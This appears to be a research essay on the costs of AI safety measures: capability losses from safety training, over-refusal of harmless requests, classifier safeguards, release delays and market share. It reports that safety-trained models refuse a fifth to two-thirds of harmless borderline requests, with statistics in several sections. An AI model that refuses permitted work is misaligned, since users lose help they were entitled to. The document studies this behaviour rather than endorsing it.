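Sun and colleagues used a method that removes the part of a training update where safety and reasoning conflict and keeps the rest. If there is no conflict, the update is unchanged. They also trained the models on mathematics and programming at the same time.

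| Size of model | Average capability score, before and after | Average safety score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9% → 47.4% | 31.0% → 82.7% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% → 64.8% | 44.0% → 92.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% → 73.8% | 65.8% → 94.3% |

They then applied it to DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model in these experiments at 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

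These numbers make the method look slightly better than it is, because the treated models had extra practice in mathematics and programming and the untreated ones didn't. It would be fairer to compare them with models that had the extra practice but no safety training, which might reveal a small loss that the practice has hidden. The 7-billion-parameter model also dropped 6 points on one programming test, which isn't visible in the averages. Even so, a loss of a point or two is much smaller than the 31 points in *Safety Tax*.

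### A theory of which losses will last

Young offers a reason, based on a measure called the tax rate, to expect that some of these losses will disappear as models grow and others won't. The tax rate measures how much the safety direction inside a model overlaps with the directions of its abilities.

The tax rate determines how much safety a developer can have for free. We can split the safety direction, which has length 1, into a part that affects abilities and a part at right angles to them. By Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the two lengths add up to 1. The tax rate is the square of the first length, so the second is

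**free share of the safety gain = √(1 − tax rate)**

A developer can get 90% of the possible safety gain without making the model less capable when the tax rate is 0.19, and 50% when it is 0.75.

Young's main result is that the tax rate has two sources. One is the slight overlap between unrelated concepts, which occurs because a model has to represent more concepts than its internal space has dimensions. If the directions representing these concepts are random, the overlap adds about *m*/*d* to the tax rate, where *m* is the number of abilities unrelated to safety and *d* is the number of dimensions. With 100 such abilities, it adds about 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in a model with 10,000. This part of the tax rate shrinks only if *d* grows faster than *m*.

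The rest of the tax comes from abilities that really are related to safety, and it doesn't shrink as models grow. Persuading people and manipulating them may take much the same skill, as may making medicines and making poisons. Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to fade with size, and the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry to stay. If that is right, drug companies will still notice the effects of safety training in models large enough that accounting firms no longer do.

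The experiments fit the prediction that larger models lose less capability. Anthropic found this pattern in its own models in 2021 and 2022. On the three tests that Xie and colleagues gave both models, DirectRefusal lowered scores by an average of 47 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26 for the 32-billion-parameter model. But other theories would also predict this, and Young hasn't tested the more distinctive prediction about chemistry and arithmetic.

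The theory also assumes that concepts are straight lines in the model's internal space and that safety training changes the model only slightly. It describes average behavior. It does not cover a model's resistance to people trying to trick it, and Young expects the tax to be higher there.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that starts refusing harmless requests becomes less useful, but its mathematics score may not fall, because mathematics questions rarely look dangerous. Measuring this over-refusal requires separate tests made up of harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

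Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model in Xie and colleagues' experiment answered every harmless request on XSTest, one of these tests. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it answered only about half. After training on R1-ACT, it answered 81%, probably because R1-ACT includes examples in which the model considers a request and decides it is harmless. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on just ten harmful examples from R1-ACT, its average safety score still rose from 38% to 88%, but it answered only 44% of the harmless requests, because learning to tell them from harmful ones takes many more examples.

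Sun and colleagues measured over-refusal on three tests for different versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22% | 96% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 48% | 99% |
| R1-ACT | 49% | 79% |
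| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |

Every version that scored above 90% for safety refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests. SAVeR² almost eliminated the drop in exam scores, but even its better version refused more than four times as many harmless requests as the original model. A developer that looked only at exam scores would miss most of the usefulness the model lost in training.

These percentages are much higher than a typical customer would see, since the tests consist entirely of borderline requests. If one request in a hundred is borderline, a refusal rate of 22% on those means the model wrongly refuses about two requests in a thousand. If half of a computer security firm's requests are borderline, the model would wrongly refuse 11% of all the firm's requests. The rates also describe small open models, and the leading commercial models may do considerably better.

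### Whether more capable models are safer

Capable models often do well on safety tests, which seems to contradict the idea of a trade-off. In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested models on roughly 200 questions they had written about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Larger models did somewhat better, even without a prompt meant to encourage those qualities, but the researchers hadn't tried to separate good behavior from ability.

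In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. With such benchmarks, a developer could claim to have improved safety without making its model less capable, when it had only built a more capable model.

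Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* and concluded that reasoning ability and training methods influenced safety more than size or architecture did. The three safest were all reasoning models. The safest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, ranked above a larger model from the same family, which was also in the top three.

Li and colleagues suggest that the large differences between model families reflect how much each developer has invested in safety research. The omitted-variable problem arises again here, because a rich developer can afford both a capable model and a good safety team. Capability and safety would then rise together across developers even if every safety measure made the model it was applied to slightly less capable.

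Experiments on a single model avoid that problem, and their results are less encouraging. Users of the open model Qwen3 can switch its reasoning on and off without changing its weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used this switch to compare the two modes in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*.

| Size of Qwen3 | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
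|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning made the model less safe at every size, although the two larger models were much safer than the two smaller ones with or without it. So whether capability and safety go together depends on where the capability comes from. Li and colleagues viewed reasoning more favorably, but they compared models from different developers, which also differ in their training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which reviews research up to June 2025, also concludes that advanced reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

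Safety scores can also rise because a model has become less capable. When Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for a Spanish swear word beginning with F, it gave one. After training on SafeChain, it still attempted an answer but failed to produce such a word. A model that fails at harmful tasks because it is less capable will also fail at useful ones.

### Small models and safety added last

Nearly all of these experiments add safety training to a finished open model, usually one with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Commercial developers can combine safety training with other training from an earlier stage. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained R1 for harmlessness while continuing to refine its reasoning. Mixing in other training reduced the capability losses in several experiments, so experiments that add safety training last probably overstate how much capability a model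 would lose in a well-planned program.

Many of the "before" models had already received some safety training from their developers. Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to only 1.4% of the requests on one standard test before Niu and colleagues began their own safety training. Their experiment therefore measures how additional safety training affects capability, not the total effect of safety training.

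Exam questions may understate the loss of capability in agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. Suppose safety training reduces an agent's chance of completing each step correctly from 99.9% to 99.8%. No ordinary exam would detect the change, but the agent's chance of finishing a 100-step task without an error would fall from about 90% to 82%, which a business customer would notice.

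Comparing a leading commercial model with the same model without its safety training would settle whether the training makes it less capable. No developer publishes a version without it, with good reason, since anyone could use that version for the purposes the training is meant to prevent. Outsiders have only results from small models, which lost between 0 and 40 points depending on the method, and they can't tell where in that range Claude, GPT or Gemini would fall.

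## What safety work costs in money, computing power and time

A safety measure that leaves a model's test scores unchanged can still require staff and computing power and cause weeks of delay. Developers publish few figures on any of this. The available figures suggest that staff and testing cost little compared with a leading developer's revenue, but that delay can be very expensive.

### Staff and computing power

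The most recent figures on staff come from Anthropic. Nolan reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards before it began moving the 100 or more that Amodei announced in November 2026. If 150 people move in all, and each costs $2 million a year in pay, shares and computing power, the total is $300 million a year, less than 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

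In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety work, pledging 20% of what it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Because the pledge was based on a fixed amount, its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added computing power. If the total grew tenfold, the pledge would equal only 2% of it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

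### Testing and legal compliance

*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini, and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson worked for the Center for AI Policy and was arguing for mandatory testing, but described the estimate as rough and said testing would still be cheap even if the estimate were far off.

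Developers now test much more than Wilson's $235,000 budget would cover. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, outsiders in a paid program spent over 1,000 hours looking for ways around its safeguards. At $200 an hour, that work alone would use up most of the budget. Anthropic also hired specialist testing organizations, and Johnson reported that it has since given outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have.

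Wilson's conclusion holds even if the program costs 50 times the estimate. That would be about $12 million, or 1.2% of the $1 billion that forecasters expected a training run to cost by 2027. But the estimate covers only the tests. If they reveal a problem, the developer also has to repair the model or wait, and that may cost far more.

There is less evidence on the cost of complying with the law. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with its draft rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000,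 plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That estimate was for products such as hiring software, so it is of little use for estimating compliance costs at companies like OpenAI.

The leading developers were already doing much of what these laws require, which keeps the extra cost down. The laws also apply to their rivals, so complying shouldn't put one large developer behind another. Amodei nevertheless listed Anthropic's role in SB 53 among nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). If he is right, most of the cost of Anthropic's role in SB 53 probably came from angering the law's opponents.

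### The running cost of safeguards

Developers pay for testing mostly per model, but they pay for a safeguard classifier every time someone uses the model. This classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from responding.

Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its first "constitutional classifiers", which it trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content, increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 the company described a new version that added only about 1% to computing and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. Most of the saving came from giving every conversation a first check that uses little computing power and sending only suspicious ones to a more thorough classifier. For a developer that spends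 $10 billion a year on running its models, the annual cost of the classifiers would fall from about $2.4 billion to about $100 million.

The next generation of models needed broader safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the classifiers would catch harmless requests. It didn't say how much computing power the safeguards used.

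The 5% is a share of sessions and the 0.05% is a share of requests, so the difference between them doesn't show a hundredfold increase. If a session has 50 requests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions will trigger it at least once.

How much the safeguards affect a customer depends on the subject of the customer's work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on the GPQA science exam fell from 93.2% to 55.6% because of its safeguards. Much of that exam is chemistry and biology, so a chemist would notice the safeguards far more than an accountant. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8. Its overall score was 22.0%, which implies the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% on the same test.

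Anthropic has since reduced false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. With Fable 5.1 in September, the cybersecurity safeguards caused about 60% fewer interruptions per coding session, according to a company statement quoted by Kelly. But the burden of classifiers doesn't simply fall with practice. Anthropic also said that the cybersecurity safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model, because it wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

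Safeguards also affect sales. Constantin reports that rivals sometimes cite the strictness of Anthropic's biology safeguards in their sales pitches. Fable 5 also came with a rule that Anthropic would keep all business customers' traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks. Mowshowitz listed data retention problems among the reasons for the company's slower third quarter. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" by using a safeguard to limit Fable 5's help with AI research without telling users.

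Customers pay some of the direct cost. If a classifier blocks a request before the model produces any output, Anthropic charges for the request when the subject is biology, but not when it is cybersecurity. The company says false alarms are rarer in the categories it charges for.

### Why company accounts don't settle the matter

No leading developer reports safety as a separate item in its accounts, and one would be hard to interpret because much of the spending also serves other purposes. For example, a developer might pay $100 million for a monitoring system that detects both dangerous misuse and ordinary faults, such as agents that get stuck. A system for faults alone would have cost $70 million, and one for misuse alone $80 million. The safety cost could therefore be counted as $30 million, the extra spent to detect misuse as well as faults, or as $80 million, the cost of detecting misuse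 alone.

The developer could reasonably say that safety cost it $30 million, the amount it added to a system the business needed anyway. It could also say $80 million, by treating fault detection as a cheap extra. A company will prefer the larger figure if it wants to look careful and the smaller if it wants to reassure shareholders. Only the $30 million counts towards the competitive cost, but to calculate it an outsider would need to know what the system would have cost without the safety additions, and the developer never built that version.

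Accounts also leave out some costs completely, such as the revenue a developer loses when it holds back a finished model until its safeguards improve. The delay itself may add very little to expenses.

### Delay

Safety work probably hurts a leading developer most by delaying it. The best evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic first filed on October 26, 2026, in which the company disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights against theft. It warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of the effect's size.

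This delay may be the same one that Amodei announced on November 30. If so, adding the two would count it twice, and the jump in Anthropic's share price that day would be even harder to interpret. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) had publicized the earlier disclosure a month before, so investors might already have known about most of the delay.

Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that model versions released in the preceding six months brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. We can use this to estimate roughly what a delay costs. Mowshowitz gives the quarter's revenue as $16.8 billion, and 80% of that is about $13.4 billion, or $4.5 billion a month.

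Anthropic wouldn't lose all of this if a new version came late, because many customers would keep using the old one. Nobody knows what share it would lose, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Share of new-version revenue lost | One month's delay | Six weeks | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 25% | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
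| 50% | $2.2 billion | $3.1 billion | $9.0 billion |

Even the smallest figure is larger than the $300 million a year that the 150 transferred employees would cost. The largest is 20 times the smallest, mainly because the share lost and the length of the delay are so uncertain.

The 80% figure doesn't help much in choosing a row. If Anthropic automatically moved every customer to a new version twice a year, new versions would bring in 100% of its revenue even if no customer cared about the improvements. A better guide would be how many customers leave when a rival's model is ahead. Anthropic seems to worry about losing customers to rivals. In September 2026 it was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

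### What the calculation leaves out

The table shows lost revenue. Lost profit would be smaller because a developer that sells less also spends less on running its models. If running them takes 40 cents of every dollar of revenue, a loss of $0.45 billion in sales reduces profit by $0.27 billion. Anthropic's operating margin, which Mowshowitz puts at 11%, is the wrong figure for this calculation because it also subtracts salaries and research spending, which don't fall when a sale is lost.

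A shortage of computing power further reduces the cost of delay. A developer whose computers are fully occupied can't serve a new model without serving less of an old one, so delay costs it only the difference between what the two models would earn on the same computers. When Fable 5 came out, for example, Anthropic planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed.

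Other omissions make the table's figures too low. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, or about 13% a month. If a delay pushed all of this growth back by a month, revenue would be about 12% lower, or $0.65 billion in an average month of that quarter. This loss would continue for as long as the growth did, but the table's figures include it only until the new model arrives. Customers who switch to a rival during the delay may not come back, and the developer's own researchers have to work with an older model until the delay ends.

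The figures also apply best to delays in releasing a finished model, because a developer delayed during pre-training might make up some of the time before release.

The table also leaves out what the developer gains by waiting. If a six-week delay costs $0.6 billion and lowers by 3 percentage points the chance of a theft that would cost the company $20 billion, the expected savings equal the cost of the delay. The $20 billion and the 3 percentage points are invented, and developers have little experience to base real estimates on.

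### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models in 2026 is the best recent example of a costly delay. Amodei said in October that the company first had models of this class in February. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to LLM Stats, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold the model.

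The model went first to the partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, a program to fix flaws in important software before attackers could find them. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined at the launch, and more than 40 other organizations got access. The total had grown to about 200 by June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

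These organizations paid $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and $125 per million tokens of output, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million because it paid only to run the model. Everyone else could still buy the Opus models, which Anthropic kept improving during the spring.

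On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with the new classifiers, at $10 and $50 per million tokens. Less than three months earlier, it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, remained restricted. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is also restricted, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that only vetted security and life science users can access it.

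The public therefore waited about four months after the first model of this class existed. Safety probably doesn't account for all of that, because a developer always needs time to test a new model and find the computers to run it. If Anthropic would have taken two months anyway, the safety measure delayed the release by about two months.

Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the two new models, and the company disabled both for everyone, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that access returned on July 1. Any estimate of the delay's cost based on second-quarter sales has to exclude the three weeks without access, since Anthropic did not choose them.

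Rivals caught up sooner on some tasks than on others. In April, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was already at 95.2%, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 74.4%. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 led on nearly every benchmark it tested, although GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on Agents' Last Exam.

Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity lasted longer. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), the company predicted in June that many others might have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. By October, about eight months after February, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. For half of those eight months, Anthropic had sold Mythos only to selected partners. Constantin quotes Amodei's estimate that "we likely sacrificed a significant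 chunk of a several-month model lead."

We can estimate the cost of the delay very roughly. Mowshowitz's figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. If new versions had again earned 80% of revenue, they would have brought in about $3.1 billion a month. Losing 10% of that income over a two-month delay would have cost about $0.6 billion, and losing half of it over a four-month delay would have cost about $6.2 billion.

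The lower end seems more plausible. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters while it was holding the model back, so it can't have lost a large part of its customers. Revenue might still have grown faster with an earlier release, especially if Anthropic had enough computing power to meet the demand. The delay also brought benefits, including publicity and close relationships with large companies that might buy more later.

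### Delays at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has restricted releases since 2019. That year, it published its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months because it feared people would use the model to produce disinformation. Two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the largest version before OpenAI did. The delay cost OpenAI little because it wasn't selling the model.

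OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months after training ended in August 2022, partly for safety work, and released it in March 2023. GPT-4 still led the field for most of the following year. A delay that long would be much riskier commercially now, when American developers are usually only a few months apart.

More recently, OpenAI has used much the same approach as Anthropic. Axios reported in June 2026 that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its models with strong cybersecurity skills only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Because OpenAI held back similar models at about the same time, these measures probably put Anthropic at less of a competitive disadvantage than if it had acted alone.

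Google's experience with its chatbot LaMDA gives developers the strongest reason to fear delay. Google demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but did not offer the public a chatbot based on it until March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In December 2022, Google's managers told employees that errors could damage its reputation more than a small company's. OpenAI gained a lead in chatbots that Google might have had. But we can't tell how much of the delay was due to safety, because Google also had a commercial reason to be cautious. A chatbot could take users away from its search engine and the advertisements that paid for it.

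All these examples may understate what a typical delay would cost, because developers choose when to wait. Fortune (2026) observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave. If so, they accept only the delays they expect to cost little, and outsiders rarely hear about the ones they reject.

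## Whether safer developers hold less of the market

If safety measures put developers at a competitive disadvantage, the most careful ones should sell less than the rest. In late 2026 the opposite seemed to be true, because Anthropic had the best independent safety grade and also sold the most AI to businesses. This doesn't show that safety measures increase sales, since the comparison covers only a few companies and they differ in much more than their safety measures.

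### Grades and sales in 2026

The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition, and Anthropic led in five of the six areas, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). The grades in the table come from *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

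*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) gives the revenue of the two largest independent developers. It also cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures of how businesses divide their spending on APIs, the interfaces that let a company's own software use a model. The valuations are from *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

| | Safety grade | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Business API spending | Value in late November |
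|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | $17 billion | 55% | about $1.2 trillion |
| OpenAI | C | $10 billion | slightly more than half of Anthropic's share | $1.25 trillion (private) |
| Google DeepMind | C | no comparable figure | third | part of Alphabet |
| Meta | D+ | no comparable figure | 9% in mid-2025 | part of Meta |
| xAI | F | no comparable figure | small | part of SpaceX |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | no comparable figure | 1% in mid-2025 | private |

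Consumers still prefer OpenAI's ChatGPT, though Pejic writes that its lead is shrinking dramatically and that Google has the momentum. So the safest developer leads among businesses, while OpenAI, which is slightly less safe, leads among consumers. Anthropic's shares rose by about a third in the week to December 1, which probably made it more valuable than OpenAI.

These figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts nearly everything customers pay for Claude through cloud companies as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI leaves its partners' cut out of revenue, according to Goldman Sachs analysts cited in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* (赵, Zhao). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 and OpenAI would record $80. But using OpenAI's method would erase Anthropic's lead only if it reduced Anthropic's revenue by 41%, which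 seems unlikely.

The business shares come from investors with a stake in the result. Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies around the start of 2026. It found that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production, 44% used Anthropic's, and OpenAI received about 56% of the spending, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The two firms measured different kinds of spending at different times, so they could both be right. Andreessen Horowitz's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which OpenAI also led Anthropic, at around 85% to 55%.

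Spending also understates how much people use models from the developers with the worst grades. If DeepSeek charged a tenth of its rivals' prices, 1% of spending would buy about 9% of total usage. Companies that download a free model and run it themselves don't appear in API spending.

### A nearly perfect correlation

The case that safety pays looks even stronger in data from mid-2025. BigDATAwire reported Menlo's estimates of how much businesses used each developer's models, and the July 2025 AI Safety Index gave each developer a numerical score.

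| | Safety score, July 2025 | Share of business use, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 32% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.06 | 9% |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1% |

The correlation between the two columns is above 0.99. The index also includes scores for xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, which aren't in Menlo's reported figures. If we count their shares as zero, the correlation is still 0.94.

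A correlation of 0.99 is far too strong to be the effect of safety. It would mean that safety accounted for 98% of the differences in market share, leaving almost nothing for price or quality to explain. Studies of ordinary companies found an average correlation of about 0.1 between responsibility and profit. More likely, the developers with the best models also had the money and staff to publish safety policies and test results, which earn good grades.

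I also chose a favorable market and date. In the index's December 2024 edition, Anthropic already had the best grade, a C compared with OpenAI's D+, but in Menlo's survey for that year OpenAI had 34% of the business market and Anthropic had 24%. If the second column measured consumer use, ChatGPT would be at the top.

Similarly, Anthropic's safety grade was C+ in both July 2025 and July 2026, while its quarterly revenue rose twelvefold, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. Because the grade didn't change, it can't explain much of that growth.

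### How many developers a fair test would need

Suppose the true correlation between safety and market success is 0.1, as in the research on ordinary companies. Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real link at the 5% significance level. The number of companies they need is approximately

**n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))**

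and *r* is the true correlation. For *r* = 0.1, *z* is also about 0.1, so *n* is about 28² + 3, or roughly 780.

| True correlation | Companies needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 780 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.79 | 10 |

Perhaps ten developers in the world train models near the frontier. A study of ten companies can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.79. If the true correlation is 0.1, the study has a 6% chance of finding a significant result, compared with 5% if there were no correlation. To be significant, the measured correlation would have to be at least 0.63 in either direction, more than six times the size of the true one, and about a fifth of significant results would be negative.

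A result near zero would be just as uninformative. If a researcher measured a correlation of 0.1 among ten developers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.56 to 0.69, which includes both a serious competitive disadvantage and a large advantage. Using quarterly figures for the same ten developers adds less information than the number of data points suggests, because a developer that is careful and successful in one quarter is usually both in the next.

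Anthropic has the best safety grade in the industry, a C+, and still leads in business sales, so the kind of safety measures that earn that grade don't make success impossible. But a correlation across ten companies can't show whether Anthropic would have sold more without them.

### Other reasons for Anthropic's rise

Anthropic has presented itself as a safety-minded company since 2021, but most of its business came later. According to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, Menlo dates the company's rise to June 2024, when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some businesses switched from GPT-4 because the new model was better. Menlo estimated in mid-2025 that Claude had 42% of the AI coding market, twice OpenAI's share. Programming has since become one of the main things businesses buy AI for.

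Anthropic also concentrated on businesses, while OpenAI put consumers first, a choice Pejic considers a key mistake. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was considering moving away from video generators, browsers and devices to focus on business customers. It also reports that Anthropic received over 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, up from 40% in early December. During those months Anthropic weakened its best-known safety commitment by dropping its promise to pause development. Its dispute with the Pentagon also brought a surge of app downloads in March, so the period isn't a clean test of whether safety commitments help or hurt market share.

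Computing supply also limits how much a developer can sell. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Anthropic also sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so many businesses can buy Claude from a cloud company they already use.

A few large buyers can have a big effect on revenue totals. Two customers accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, or more than $3 billion, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*.

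Safety could still play a part in these explanations. Some researchers may have joined Anthropic because of its safety policies and then helped build the coding models that customers wanted. In that case, comparing only developers with equally good coding models would leave out a benefit of safety. The studies of ordinary companies had the same problem with research spending.

### Slower growth in the third quarter

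Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 144% in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The slowdown was milder in dollars, as the company added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before.

Most of that increase had happened by July. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, wrote that Anthropic had reported July revenue equivalent to $65 billion a year, or $5.4 billion for the month. That leaves an average of about $5.8 billion a month for August and September. Blodget suggested that the flattening might be due to a summer lull, a shortage of computing power, weaker demand or a shift to cheaper Chinese models.

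Price also contributed to the slowdown. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic also took a hard line on discounts for customers who had used up the tokens they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening. Of the reasons Mowshowitz gave for the slowdown, only the data-retention terms on Fable are a safety measure.

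According to Pejic, OpenAI's revenue was also growing at roughly 50% a quarter. So Anthropic stopped gaining on its main rival in the third quarter but didn't fall far behind. By late November, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year.

### What buyers say they want

Surveys of buyers can at least separate safety from other reasons for choosing a model. In a 2024 Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), 46% of organizations mentioned security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, while 44% mentioned price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities.

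The lead is too small to mean much. Menlo surveyed 600 American decision-makers, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points, or more if only some of them answered the question. The four percentages add up to 173%, so respondents could give several reasons, and we can't tell from the survey which one decided their choice. "Security and safety" is also a broad category, which a bank might choose only to keep its documents private.

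Menlo's mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical leaders gave a different impression. BigDATAwire quotes a partner at the firm as saying teams were "prioritizing real performance in production". Only 11% had changed suppliers in the previous year, so even a strong preference for safety would have led few customers to switch in that time.

### How people vote and what they use

People's choices are better evidence than their stated reasons. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2025, Stefan Pasch analyzed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons, using a classifier to identify refusals. Refusals on ethical grounds won far less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals because the model lacked the ability. Voters were more tolerant when the request was highly sensitive, such as one about illegal content,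 and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

The damage to a model's overall ranking can still be small. Suppose a model that normally wins half of its votes starts refusing 2% of requests and wins only 10% of those. Its overall win rate falls from 50% to 49.2%, or about 6 points on the Elo scale that such rankings use. It could drop a place or two among closely matched models, but most users wouldn't notice.

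The votes are also weak evidence of what businesses prefer. Visitors to the site pay nothing, and some of them are testing what a model will refuse. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers may want it to refuse some requests, even if anonymous visitors dislike those refusals.

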